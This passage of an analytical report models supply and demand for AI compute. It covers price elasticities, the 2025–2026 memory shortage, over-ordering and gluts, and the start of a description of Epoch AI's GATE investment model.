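If *e* is not 1, spending no longer triples. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), which studies networks that sell computing for AI alongside cryptocurrency mining, proves that when *e* is above 1, total spending falls as the price rises. It predicts that demand for AI inference will be elastic (*e* above 1), because cheaper computing makes new uses worthwhile. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) instead sets *e* between 0.2 and 0.7, on the grounds that computing is a small part of the value of an AI service.

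| Short run, s = 0.3 | Quantity | Price | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | 1.95x | 2.38x | 4.6x |
| e = 1 | 1.76x | 1.70x | 3.0x |
| e = 2 | 1.64x | 1.35x | 2.2x |

The number of chips varies by less than a fifth across the table while spending more than doubles, so uncertainty about *e* makes spending forecasts much less certain than chip forecasts. The value of *e* also depends on the mix of users. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) ranks users by price sensitivity, from independent developers, who are very sensitive, to companies running robots or medical diagnosis, which need answers at almost any price. As such companies make up more of the market, *e* falls and supply shocks move prices more. If supply halves and *s* is 0.3, the price rises to 1.7 times its original level when *e* is 1 and to 4 times when *e* is 0.2.

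Better algorithms also shift demand. If a developer gets twice as much work from each chip, the cost of that work halves, and at an unchanged chip price the number of chips wanted changes by a factor of 2^(e−1), where *e* is now the elasticity of demand for the work. With e = 1, people want twice as much work, so demand for chips does not change. With e = 1.5 and s = 2, chip output rises to 1.22x and effective compute to 2.44x. With e = 0.5 and the same s, chip output falls to 0.76x and effective compute rises to only 1.52x. Multiplying the chip forecast by the algorithmic gain is correct if *e* is 1 or if the supply of chips cannot respond, and is a reasonable approximation near those cases.

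### A supply curve in a model of the whole economy

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, put the same supply curve into a model of employment. They write it as:

X = κ·p^η

*X* is the quantity of compute, *p* is its price (not the logarithm of its price), *κ* is the scale of the infrastructure, and *η* is the elasticity of supply. In logarithmic form, a change in *κ* becomes the shock *b* and *η* becomes *s*. The price rises with output because each unit of compute uses more of the economy's goods than the one before. In the paper's benchmark *η* is 1, so doubling compute doubles its price. The same doubling would raise the price 16-fold if *η* were 0.25, and by 19 per cent if *η* were 4.

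The model derives demand from firms' choices. Firms give a task to AI if the compute, plus the human time needed to review and correct the result, costs less than having a person do it. When compute gets more expensive, firms give the tasks that need the most compute back to people.

Esposito and Zhang then simulate a 50 per cent improvement in compute efficiency together with a 25 per cent cut in the effort it takes to start a new project. After 15 years, consumption is 6.5 per cent higher in the benchmark, 8.0 per cent higher with *η* at 4, and 5.7 per cent higher with *η* at 0.25. The elasticity of compute supply therefore affects how much people gain from better AI, but the effect is modest given that *η* varies 16-fold. However, *η* is an assumption and stays constant over the 15 years. A compute forecaster could borrow the equation but would need *η* to rise as new factories open.

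### How prices narrow the range

Suppose the baseline is 100 million H100e, and demand and supply vary independently, each with a 90 per cent range from half to double its baseline value. Multiplying the two gives a range of 38 million to 267 million. With e = s = 1, the quantity formula becomes (a + b)/2, which has half the logarithmic spread of the plain product, so the range narrows to 61 million to 163 million.

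Part of the uncertainty is now in the price. When demand is high and supply is low, their product is about average and so is the number of chips, but the price is very high. In this example, the price has the same relative range as the quantity, from 0.61 to 1.63 times its baseline. Reporting only the number of chips in a scenario therefore understates how uncertain the market is.

For independent shocks of equal size, the width of the range is √(s² + e²)/(s + e) times the width of either shock.

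| e = 1 and | 90 per cent range (million H100e) |
|---|---|
| s = 0 | 50–200 |
| s = 0.3 | 57–174 |
| s = 1 | 61–163 |
| s = 2 | 60–168 |
| Plain product | 38–267 |

Correlated shocks widen these ranges. Memory makers build new lines because they expect more demand, so the two shocks will often rise together. If they move in lockstep and e = s = 1, the range is 50 million to 200 million, still narrower than the 25 million to 400 million for the product.

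The supply shock should come from the bottleneck calculation, with *b* taken from the smallest capacity in each random draw. The same simulation can draw the elasticities, which are also uncertain.

### When a forecast of supply is enough

Many compute forecasts leave out demand, and there is a good argument for doing so if factories are full and no one can add capacity within the forecast period. Then *s* is zero, and the formulas reduce to q = b and p = (a − b)/e, so output equals capacity regardless of demand. In the worked case, makers would sell 1.5 times as many chips at twice the price. If demand grew tenfold instead of threefold, the price would be higher but the number of chips would be the same.

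Europe 2031 uses this argument to explain why hosting more data centres in Europe would hardly change the world's total compute. It says the supply chain is "already producing chips at close to maximum capacity", wherever the chips end up. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise finds that chip production became a binding constraint on the AI build-out in 2026 and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

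Demand is also much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size grows about 3.4x a year. It estimates that demand for such tokens at current prices grows roughly 10x a year, using imperfect proxies such as the number of tokens Google processes. Part of that growth probably comes from smaller and more efficient models, so demand for tokens from large models may be growing more slowly.

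With e = 1 and s = 0.3, if demand grows 10x, tokens grow 4.4x and their price 2.3x. If demand grows only 5x, tokens grow 3.7x and their price 1.3x. Halving the demand figure, the least reliable number in the calculation, lowers the quantity of tokens by only 15 per cent. A forecast of 3.4x, which ignores demand, would be fairly close in both cases, while multiplying 10 by 3.4 would give 34x.

The argument also holds if sellers don't raise prices. A chip designer may keep its list price and let customers wait, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has cut quotas at peak hours to manage demand. Such rationing changes who gets the compute and how much they pay, but factories still run at capacity.

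It depends on the factories being full, which is not quite certain even for 2025. Epoch AI puts the chance that the AI demand it tracks exceeded total supply that year at about 5 per cent for HBM and close to zero for CoWoS packaging. The remaining supply probably went partly to buyers outside the data and partly into stock, and Epoch AI warns against reading it as a precise measure of unused capacity. Still, a forecaster who treats output and capacity as equal should expect an error of several per cent.

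### Where it breaks down

A supply-only forecast can be far too high when demand falls, because factories can easily produce less than their capacity, though not much more. Say capacity has grown by half, demand halves and buyers have an elasticity of 1. With s = 0, output would stay at 1.5 times the baseline and the price would drop to a third of its old level. Makers would stop selling before the price fell that far if chips cost more to make than they sold for. If makers refused to sell below 60 per cent of the old price, buyers would take 0.5/0.6, or 0.83 times the baseline, which is little more than half of what the factories could make. A low case for compute therefore needs an estimate of demand even when the high case doesn't.

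Supply-only forecasts become less accurate over longer horizons because *s* rises with time. In the worked case, a supply-only forecast of 1.5x is 15 per cent below the short-run answer and 37 per cent below the long-run one. Uncertainty about demand also matters more in the long run. If demand could grow by anything from twofold to fivefold, the quantity ranges from 1.6x to 2.0x in the short run and from 1.8x to 3.3x in the long run. No fixed date separates the short run from the long run, because larger projects have longer lead times. In Epoch AI's extrapolation, these longer lead times delay a cluster that would otherwise be ready around 2030 to about 2035.

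AI buyers can also take capacity from makers of phones and PCs, which is quick because the factories already exist. If world production of an input is fixed, the elasticity of supply to AI equals the other buyers' elasticity of demand times the ratio of their share of production to AI's share.

By Epoch AI's count, the four largest AI chip designers used 12 per cent of advanced logic in 2025, and other buyers used the remaining 88 per cent. If those buyers had a demand elasticity of 0.5, the elasticity of supply to AI would be 0.5 × 88/12, or about 3.7, even with no new factories. For packaging and HBM, where other buyers used less than 10 per cent, the elasticity would be below 0.06.

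A chip's supply elasticity depends mostly on its scarce inputs. If makers use inputs in fixed proportions, the inverse of the chip's elasticity is the average of the inverses for its inputs, weighted by their shares of the cost. If memory is two-thirds of the cost and has an elasticity of 0.2, and everything else has a generous 3.7, the chip's elasticity is about 0.3, so plentiful wafers do little to raise chip output until memory makers expand.

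Outbidding phone makers also gets harder as AI takes more of the wafers. An elasticity of 3.7 falls to 0.5 when AI takes half of all output. Europe 2031's lithography limit of 390–430 GW assumes that AI gets half of EUV capacity. If AI got 60 per cent, the limit would be about 470–520 GW. The actual share depends on how much AI buyers will pay and how readily other buyers give up chips, so the forecast includes an assumption about demand.

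### When more compute raises demand

So far, extra compute has only lowered the price. With investment feedback, it also raises demand. Let *f* be the percentage by which demand rises, at an unchanged price, for each per cent of extra compute. The demand equation gains a term, and solving it with the same supply equation changes only the denominator of the quantity:

q = a + f·q − e·p

q = (s·a + e·b) / (s + e − s·f)

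With f = 0.5, the worked case changes as follows.

| | Quantity without feedback | Quantity with f = 0.5 | Price with f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, s = 0.3 | 1.76x | 1.89x | 2.18x |
| Long run, s = 2 | 2.38x | 3.67x | 1.57x |

In the short run, investors' extra money mostly raises the price. In the long run it pays for factories, and the quantity of compute can grow by more than either of the original shocks, which could not happen without feedback. In each round of feedback, one per cent more compute raises demand by *f* per cent, which leads to f·s/(s + e) per cent more compute once supply responds. In the long-run case each round is a third as large as the one before, so the total is 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …, or 1.5 times the first effect. In the short run each round is about an eighth as large as the one before.

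The rounds die away only if the denominator is positive, so *f* must be less than 1 + e/s. This limit is 4.3 in the short-run case and 1.5 in the long-run case, and it approaches 1 as supply becomes perfectly elastic. Feedback that dies away while factories are full can therefore start to grow once makers can expand. Above the limit, each round is larger than the last, and growth continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as a shortage of power or investors' money. Setting *f* = 2 in the long-run case gives a denominator of −1 and a fall in compute to 0.07 times the baseline, but this result is meaningless because no stable equilibrium exists.

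With feedback, multiplying 3 by 1.5 gives the right answer in one special case, when the elasticities of supply and demand are equal and *f* is exactly 1, because the quantity formula then becomes a + b. Anyone who multiplies a demand shock by a supply shock is in effect assuming these conditions. The value of *f* need not be constant, and full economic models calculate the response of investment from AI's returns instead of fixing it in advance.

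### Late supply and gluts

The formulas compare two equilibria and leave out what happens between them. Factories take years to build, so builders have to act on today's price or a guess about a future one. Suppose that nothing can expand at first, so output in the worked case is 1.5x and the price is 2x. If every builder expects that price to last and the long-run elasticity is 2, together they will raise total capacity to 1.5 × 2², or six times the baseline. When the new factories open, the price falls to half the baseline price.

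| | Quantity | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Before new factories open | 1.5x | 2x |
| After, if builders expected 2x to last | 6x | 0.5x |
| After, if builders foresaw one another's plans | 2.38x | 1.26x |

Economists call this the cobweb model. Its swings shrink each round if *s* is smaller than *e* and grow if *s* is larger. Here they would grow, although real markets swing less because factories stay open after the price falls. Builders would more likely stop expanding until demand caught up. Demand would have to grow another 2.5x to restore the long-run price, which would take about ten months if it tripled every year. At 50 per cent a year, it would take more than two years, and chip production would hardly grow during that time.

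Investment feedback makes the overshoot larger and the crash milder. With f = 0.5, the initial price is 2.45x, and builders who trust it expand to nine times the baseline. The price then falls back to its original level but no further, if the extra compute generates the expected demand. If investors were counting on revenue that never arrives, builders will have responded to the high price by adding factories without enough customers to fill them.

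The likelihood of an overshoot depends on who builds. *AI for AI* (2026) models investment in power generation for data centres, where new demand arrives in blocks of 225 megawatts about 26 times a year. New plants reduce the revenue of existing ones, so the investor builds mainly when available supply is low and demand is high. Rising demand makes the whole portfolio more valuable, but the investor decides whether to build based on the value the next plant would add. A company with a large market share has much more reason to hold back in this way than a small builder, because when a small builder adds a plant, its competitors lose most of the revenue.

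Even careful builders can be wrong about demand. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that after two years of growth at around 1,000 per cent a year it was nearly impossible to forecast the next year. If builders correctly plan for demand of 3x and expand supply to 2.38x, but demand then falls back to 1.5x, the price falls to 0.63 of its original level. According to the paper, better models and incomplete adoption by businesses could keep demand growing strongly, but there is too little public data to judge.

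A glut lowers chip production much more than it lowers the compute stock, and it may help AI developers, who can rent the surplus cheaply. The losses fall on whoever financed the surplus chips. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) compares the risk with the overbuilding of telecom fibre in the early 2000s, when the cables eventually proved useful, but often too late for the companies that had borrowed to lay them. Unused AI chips lose their value sooner. If price-performance improves 1.3x a year, the same money buys 1.7 times as much computing after two years, so buyers then have little reason to pay the old price for an idle chip.

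## How strongly buyers and suppliers respond

The worked case assumed a demand elasticity of 1 and a short-run supply elasticity of 0.3. Economists have measured demand elasticities in several markets close to AI compute, but not in AI compute as a whole. For supply, the best evidence is the memory shortage that began in 2025, when prices more than quadrupled in a year and output barely changed.

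### How AI users respond to token prices

The most careful estimates come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They collected prices and daily token use from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. They then compared companies that host the same open model at different prices. Comparing different models would have been misleading, because better models cost more and also attract more users.

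Their data has 32,539 observations, each covering one host's sales of one model on one day.

| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model on each day, and each host's usual sales of it | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate is too low because it mixes cheap, weak models with expensive, strong ones. The third is the most credible, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. Some of the measured response comes from OpenRouter's own software, which often picks the host for a customer, partly on price.

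A host that raises its price by 10 per cent therefore loses about 11 per cent of its tokens, but much of that use moves to another host, which needs chips to serve it. Suppose 8 of the 11 points move and 3 disappear. If every host raised its price by 10 per cent, customers could not avoid the increase by switching, and total use would fall by only about 3 per cent. The elasticity would be 1.1 for a single host and 0.3 for the market. The split between 8 and 3 is invented, but Demirer and colleagues agree that the market-wide elasticity is substantially smaller than their estimates.

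OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that the marketplace has just under 1 per cent of the market for running language models, and developers who choose a service built for easy switching probably care more about price than most. Even there, closed models had 80 per cent of the tokens on average, at about six times the price of open ones. Closed models also rarely change price, which leaves economists few price changes to study. Weighted by use, closed models' prices changed in 0.9 per cent of weeks, compared with 10.5 per cent for open models.

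### Total demand for computing

Ordinary cloud computing is a closer match for total compute demand. Hull and Sattath (2026) collected three estimates in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*. Demand for Amazon's public cloud had an elasticity of 1.2 in 2013. A recent study of different groups of virtual machines found average elasticities between 0.63 and 0.94, and another found about 0.5 in a market where customers choose between guaranteed machines and cheaper ones that the provider can reclaim. The later estimates may be lower because firms came to depend on the cloud, though the studies cover different customers and products. Demand for AI could also become less elastic as firms come to depend on it.

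Some published elasticities are simulated rather than measured. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity of 1.42 for tokens, from a simulation in which the price halves. This figure follows from the model's assumptions, so it is not evidence for them.

Demand should be more elastic over several years than within a quarter, because companies that are still learning to use a technology will not respond fully to a lower price. Brand, Demirer and colleagues tracked the processor use of nearly 100,000 cloud customers in *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies*. Firms became 33 per cent more productive in their use of the cloud in the first year, and their productivity took four years to stabilise.

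The history of token prices doesn't establish how strongly buyers respond to price in the long run. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 became about a thousand times cheaper in two years, while token use grew enormously. But models also improved greatly over those years, and users moved to the better ones, so the average price they paid per token hardly changed in 2025. No one can say how much of the growth in use came from lower prices.

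### The rebound effect

When a technology becomes more efficient, each use of it costs less, so people use it more. Economists call this the rebound effect. In the 1860s William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines improved. The extreme case, where total use of the resource rises, is called the Jevons paradox.

If better software halves the compute needed for each task and the chip price stays the same, an elasticity of 0.5 leaves chip demand at 71 per cent of its old level. The rebound in use cancels about two-fifths of the saving. With the 2013 cloud elasticity of 1.2, chip demand rises to 115 per cent of its old level. Better algorithms therefore reduce chip demand if the recent cloud estimates apply to AI, and increase it if the 2013 estimate does. Demirer and colleagues think an increase, known as the Jevons case, is unlikely in the short run but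 possible over longer periods.

### Tokens get cheaper while chips get dearer

Token prices and chip rental prices can move in opposite directions. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, but finds no clear decline for flagship models. The price of renting a given chip, however, rose by about 30 per cent between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent both raised their cloud prices in March, most sharply for advanced AI computing and high-end storage. Alibaba used its scarce AI chips to sell tokens.

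A compute scenario needs to include the rental price of chips, because it shows how scarce they are. Falling token prices mostly reflect better software and hardware. They fell in 2026 even though chips were far from plentiful.

### How long new supply takes

| Addition | Typical delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Installing delivered chips | Weeks to two quarters | CoreWeave's accounts, Epoch AI's estimates |
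| Packaging lines | About a year | TSMC nearly doubled capacity in 2025 |
| A very large data centre | One to three years, sometimes five | Epoch AI's survey of sites |
| A DRAM factory | Two to three years | Shortage in 2025, main new factories in 2028 |
| A factory for flash storage | Three years or more | Most new capacity in 2029 or later |
| A new US power plant's grid connection | Five years | Epoch AI's 2024 study |
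| A US transmission line | Ten years | Epoch AI's 2024 study |

The delays for packaging and memory are inferred from when capacity appeared, not from records of individual projects. Memory makers can add some output sooner by moving to finer manufacturing processes.

TSMC told investors in January 2026 that it would invest $52–56 billion that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. Much of this investment won't add output until 2028 or later, because a factory takes two or three years to build. ASML is increasing output even more slowly, by about 9 per cent a year according to Patel's figures, and already expects to fall short of demand for two years.

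*Certificates without Electrons?* estimates AI's effect on electricity prices in PJM. Golden and her colleagues compared areas near AI data centres with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release of large models, and controlled for weather and other causes of high demand. Wholesale prices rose by up to 25 per cent in the most affected zone.

The paper's model divides the percentage rise in demand by the elasticity of supply to get the percentage rise in price. A 25 per cent price rise would therefore fit an elasticity of 0.2 if AI added 5 per cent to demand, or 0.4 if it added 10 per cent. The paper also cites the price PJM pays power stations to be available, which rose from $30 to $270 per megawatt-day between 2023 and 2024 as data centres grew. This suggests supply is very inelastic, but the study the figures come from does not isolate the effect of data centres.

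Even so, the price of electricity barely affects how many chips companies buy. An H100 with its share of cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, or 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year. At $50 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $610 a year, and a 25 per cent increase in the price would add about $150 a year to the cost of running a $25,000 chip. The wait for a grid connection is a much more serious obstacle, so a scenario should model power mainly as a delay.

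### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

DRAM is the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. HBM consists of stacked DRAM, so all these products compete for the same factories.

Memory makers phased out DDR4 and LPDDR4, the previous generation of memory for computers and phones, in the first half of 2025. The resulting shortage spread to every type of general-purpose DRAM, according to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*. TelecomLead's *Global DRAM Market Poised for Strong Price Surge in Late 2025* (2025) reported that by the last quarter makers had almost no stock left, while cloud companies were flexible about their budgets.

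The research firms TrendForce and Counterpoint track what happened next. Revenue for two of the quarters below is calculated from Samsung's market share and TrendForce's growth rate.

| Quarter | World DRAM revenue | Change in price on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41 billion | |
| Q4 2025 | About $54 billion | Samsung's average up about 40% |
| Q1 2026 | $97 billion | Up 80–90% |
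| Q2 2026 | About $155 billion | |
| Q3 2026 | $193 billion | Up about 20% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | | Up 15–20% |

Samsung's 40 per cent increase came while the amount of memory it shipped grew by only a few per cent, according to Evertiq (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 the average price was $1.90 per gigabit. Server memory cost about $1 at the peak of the 2018 boom, on a slightly different measure, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

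Forecasters who followed the memory market closely greatly underestimated prices and revenue. In early January 2026 TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise 55–60 per cent that quarter, but by late February it had raised its forecast to 90–95 per cent. In late 2025 Counterpoint forecast a little over $400 billion of revenue for all types of memory in 2026, but DRAM alone brought in about $445 billion in nine months.

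### Who cut back and what moved to AI

Phone and PC makers cut back most. Their shipments fell by about 20 per cent, and Samsung's phone business made an operating loss while the company as a whole posted a record profit. Manufacturers also put less memory in each device, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026). In TrendForce's outlook for the fourth quarter, reported in UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*, makers of televisions and wearables buy only the minimum needed to stay on good terms with their suppliers.

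Cloud companies, by contrast, increased their orders. Memory makers had moved their most advanced lines and new capacity to server memory and HBM, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (January 2026). Phone makers' memory allocations stayed tight even as they built fewer phones. Nanya and Winbond, smaller Taiwanese firms that make older types of memory, filled part of the gap, and Nanya's revenue rose 60 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

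Different AI uses then began to compete for memory, because AI agents make heavy use of ordinary processors, which need ordinary DRAM. ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026) reports that data centres went from four AI chips per ordinary processor to two. HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because sales of other types grew faster.

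Ordinary DRAM had become more profitable than HBM by the end of 2025, so memory makers had less reason to convert lines to HBM unless HBM prices rose too. Counterpoint expects HBM prices to catch up in 2027, with the newest generation heading towards $4 per gigabit. A forecaster who models HBM separately from ordinary DRAM would miss this link and probably underestimate the cost of AI chips.

Higher memory prices also reduce how much computing a given budget buys. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the large cloud companies' capital spending will grow 98 per cent in 2026 and 50 per cent in 2027, and that memory will take 47 per cent of it in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. For every $100 these companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027, but the amount spent on everything except memory would fall from $105 in 2026 to $95 in 2027.

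On these figures, total spending rises by 50 per cent while spending on processors, buildings and power falls by 9 per cent. That looks too extreme, given how fast chip production has been growing. But even if memory took only 55 per cent of total spending in 2027, spending on everything else would grow by 27 per cent, little more than half as fast as the total.

### New supply and when it arrives

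Counterpoint does not expect the main new DRAM factories to start production until 2028. Most new capacity for NAND flash, the memory used for storage, will arrive in 2029 or later, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026*. SK Hynix has already committed at least half its 2027 and 2028 capacity to 14 large customers under long-term agreements, and the storage maker Kioxia has allocated all its 2027 capacity.

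Reports from late 2026 disagree about DRAM supply over the next few quarters. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two or three quarters. TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Both could be true if the first figure describes what is left for buyers without long-term contracts. A fall of that size in total output seems very unlikely.

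### Elasticities from the shortage

Prices rose so much that even rough data give a narrow range for how much supply responded. The figures for flash memory are the cleanest. Shipments grew 14 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球 NAND 闪存营收环比增 23% 创新高，三星领跑* (2026), and revenue rose to about six times its earlier level. The average price therefore rose to about 5.3 times its earlier level. Dividing the logarithm of 1.14 by the logarithm of 5.3 gives a supply elasticity of 0.08. UA.News puts revenue at about five times its earlier level, which would make the elasticity 0.09.

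For DRAM, Counterpoint reported revenue growth of 369 per cent and shipment growth of 4 per cent. ITHome reports the 4 per cent as growth over the previous quarter, but 조's *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성* reports it as growth over the year. If shipments grew 4 per cent over the year, the price rose 4.5-fold and the elasticity is 0.03. If they grew 4 per cent in every quarter, they rose 17 per cent over the year, the price rose fourfold and the elasticity is 0.11.

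All of these values are probably too high, because makers had planned some growth before prices rose. A one-year elasticity of 0.05 for total memory output is a reasonable central figure.

Phone and PC makers were not very responsive to price either. A 20 per cent fall in shipments against a price rise of a little over fourfold gives an elasticity of about 0.15. If they also cut the memory in each device by 10 per cent, the elasticity is about 0.23. These values are rough because phone sales may have fallen for other reasons too, and contract prices differ from the average.

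With elasticities of 0.05 for supply and 0.15 for demand, the earlier price formula implies that demand initially only a third higher than supply could have quadrupled the price. This also explains the poor forecasts, since a modest error in estimating the shortage produces a very large error in the predicted price.

AI buyers face a more elastic supply than the whole market does, because they can take memory from other buyers. If they use half of all DRAM, a 1 per cent increase in total output gives them 2 per cent more, and a 1 per cent cut by other buyers gives them 1 per cent more. With elasticities of 0.05 for total supply and 0.15 for other buyers' demand, the supply elasticity AI buyers face is 2 × 0.05 + 0.15, or 0.25.

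The same reasoning lowers the earlier estimate for logic wafers. If other wafer buyers respond as weakly as phone makers did to memory prices, the elasticity of supply to AI is 0.15 × 88/12, or 1.1, instead of 3.7. With memory at two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip, combining this value with the one for memory gives an elasticity of about 0.34 for the whole chip. The 0.3 in the worked case is therefore about right, though it may be too high because HBM also needs its own stacking and testing lines, which take time to build.

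### Why order books overstate demand

In a shortage, suppliers often share out what they have in proportion to orders, which gives customers a reason to order more than they need. Customers may also double order, which means placing the same order with several suppliers and planning to cancel all but one.

Suppose that customers need 100 units and a supplier can make 80. It ships 80 per cent of each order, so customers order 125 to get 100. The supplier can then fill only 64 per cent of each order, so they order 156. Orders are now nearly twice supply, although real demand is only 25 per cent above it. When output reaches 100, the extra 56 units of orders disappear. This happened to Cisco in 2001, when it wrote off more than $2 billion of stock after demand for its network equipment collapsed.

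Stockpiling has a similar effect even when no orders are cancelled. A company that builds up six weeks of extra stock over half a year buys 23 per cent more than it uses. If it runs that stock down over the next half-year, it buys 23 per cent less than it uses. Its purchases fall by 37 per cent from the first half-year to the second, although its use hasn't changed.

Both PC and phone makers bought ahead of need in 2026. UDN reported that in the fourth quarter PC makers were drawing on stocks of finished machines from the first half of the year and needed few new storage drives, while phone brands built most of their phones with storage they already had. Estimating use from their spring purchases would have given too high a figure. PC makers were still buying DRAM heavily at the end of the year because they expected a worse shortage in 2027.

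How much to discount an order book depends on the supplier. A chip maker can't place the same order for an EUV machine with a second supplier, though it can order earlier than it needs to. Memory buyers can play three large suppliers against each other. For AI chips, the best check is to compare orders with the number of chips installed and in use in data centres.

### From shortage to glut

The previous memory cycle shows how quickly a shortage can end. During the pandemic people bought new PCs and phones, chips ran short, and device makers built up stocks. When device sales fell in 2022, device makers used up their stocks instead of ordering more, while memory makers were still adding output. Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023. Memory makers cut production and investment, which probably left them with less capacity when AI demand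 took off.

Several of the same conditions exist now. Companies are planning factories while prices are at record highs, and many of those factories will open in 2028 and 2029. Hwang (2025), Counterpoint's research director for memory, warned that high prices could set off a downturn and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. China's YMTC has since increased its flash shipments by about 50 per cent in a year and now ships 16 per cent of the world's total.

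The main argument against a repeat is that buyers have signed contracts for years ahead. In *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*, TechInsights expects such agreements to moderate the cycle. Their price caps already cover nearly half of DRAM purchases, which limits the price rise and may make the later fall smaller. But the contracts protect suppliers only if customers can pay, and a few cloud companies account for much of the demand. If AI revenue disappointed, they would all want to renegotiate at once.

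Until 2028, a serious memory glut would probably require a fall in AI demand, because too little new capacity will open by then to cause one. After that, new supply could cause a glut even if demand kept growing. A scenario with a memory glut has to include its cause, because extra memory factories would make AI chips cheaper and more plentiful, while a collapse in AI spending would reduce chip production even though memory was cheap.

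### Ranges for a scenario

The short run here means within a year, and the long run means about four years. The short-run range for total AI compute demand includes the recent cloud estimates and lies mostly below OpenRouter's estimate for single hosts. The worked case uses a long-run value of 2 for chip supply, which is at the top of the range below because ASML's output will grow slowly.

| Elasticity | Short run | Long run | Basis |
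|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for one host's tokens | 0.7–1.5 | No estimate | Measured by Demirer and colleagues |
| Demand for cloud machines | 0.5–0.9 | No estimate | Measured, in studies collected by Hull and Sattath |
| Total demand for AI compute | 0.3–1 | 0.8–2 | Judgement |
| Phone and PC makers' demand for memory | 0.15–0.25 | 0.3–1 | Short run roughly measured in 2026, long run judgement |
| Supply of memory to all buyers | 0–0.1 | 0.5–2 | Short run roughly measured in 2026, long run judgement |
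| Supply of logic wafers to AI | 1–4 | 1–4 | Judgement, from AI's share of output |
| Supply of complete AI chips | 0.1–0.4 | 0.5–2 | Judgement |
| Supply of electricity in PJM | 0.1–0.5 | 0.5–2 | Judgement, guided by measured price rises |

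## Models in which investment responds to AI's returns

The two-curve formulas need a value for *f*, which is how strongly extra compute raises demand, and the AI Futures Model needs the leading company's compute over time as an input. Some economic models instead calculate investment from the returns that investors can expect. GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is one of the most detailed. Epoch AI released it in March 2025 with a technical paper, *GATE* (2025), and an interactive version that anyone can run.

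### GATE's three modules

GATE is an integrated assessment model, a type of model that climate researchers use to combine physical science with economics. Its first module turns spending into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into work, and the third turns work into economic output, part of which pays for more compute.

In the second module, the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. By default, AI can do 10 per cent of the economy's tasks at the start. The share begins to rise when the largest run reaches roughly 10³⁰·⁵ effective FLOP and reaches 100 per cent at 10³⁶·⁵, so each tenfold increase in between adds about 15 percentage points. Compute that isn't used for training is used to run "digital workers". One digital worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task and about 10²⁴ for the hardest.

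The third module combines people, digital workers and ordinary capital. Tasks complement one another, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from automating the rest. This is a less strict version of the bottleneck rule for chips. Under the default settings, if AI did a third of all tasks in unlimited quantities, the economy's total labour input would rise by a factor of only 1.9, or 2.8 if the displaced people moved to the remaining tasks.

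A single imaginary planner then divides each year's output between consumption, AI hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital. Automation increases the output available to invest, and the prospect of further automation makes investing more worthwhile. The planner looks ahead, so investment can surge years before AI earns much. To find the best plan, the software adjusts five choices a year over 160 years until it can no longer increase the value of present and future consumption, discounted at 5 per cent a year.

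### From dollars to effective compute

Three quantities determine how much effective compute the planner has. *Q* is the stock of hardware, measured in FLOP per year. *H* is hardware efficiency, the FLOP per year that a dollar buys, which starts at 10¹⁸. *S* is software efficiency, which starts at 1 and doubles when developers need half as many operations for the same result. A dollar therefore buys *H* × *S* of effective compute.

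If *i* is the value of the hardware delivered each year at its ordinary price, and 30 per cent of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, the stock changes by:

dQ/dt = i·H − 0.3·Q

Effective compute, *C*, is Q × S while computing is far below the planet's limits on waste heat. It changes by:

dC/dt = C × (growth rate of S) − 0.3·C + i·H·S

Better software improves every chip already installed, unlike better hardware, which improves only new purchases. At the default rate, software efficiency initially grows 70 per cent a year, so effective compute would still grow 40 per cent a year if everyone stopped buying chips.

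Spending on research, *R*, determines the growth rate of each kind of efficiency. For hardware, the formula is:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

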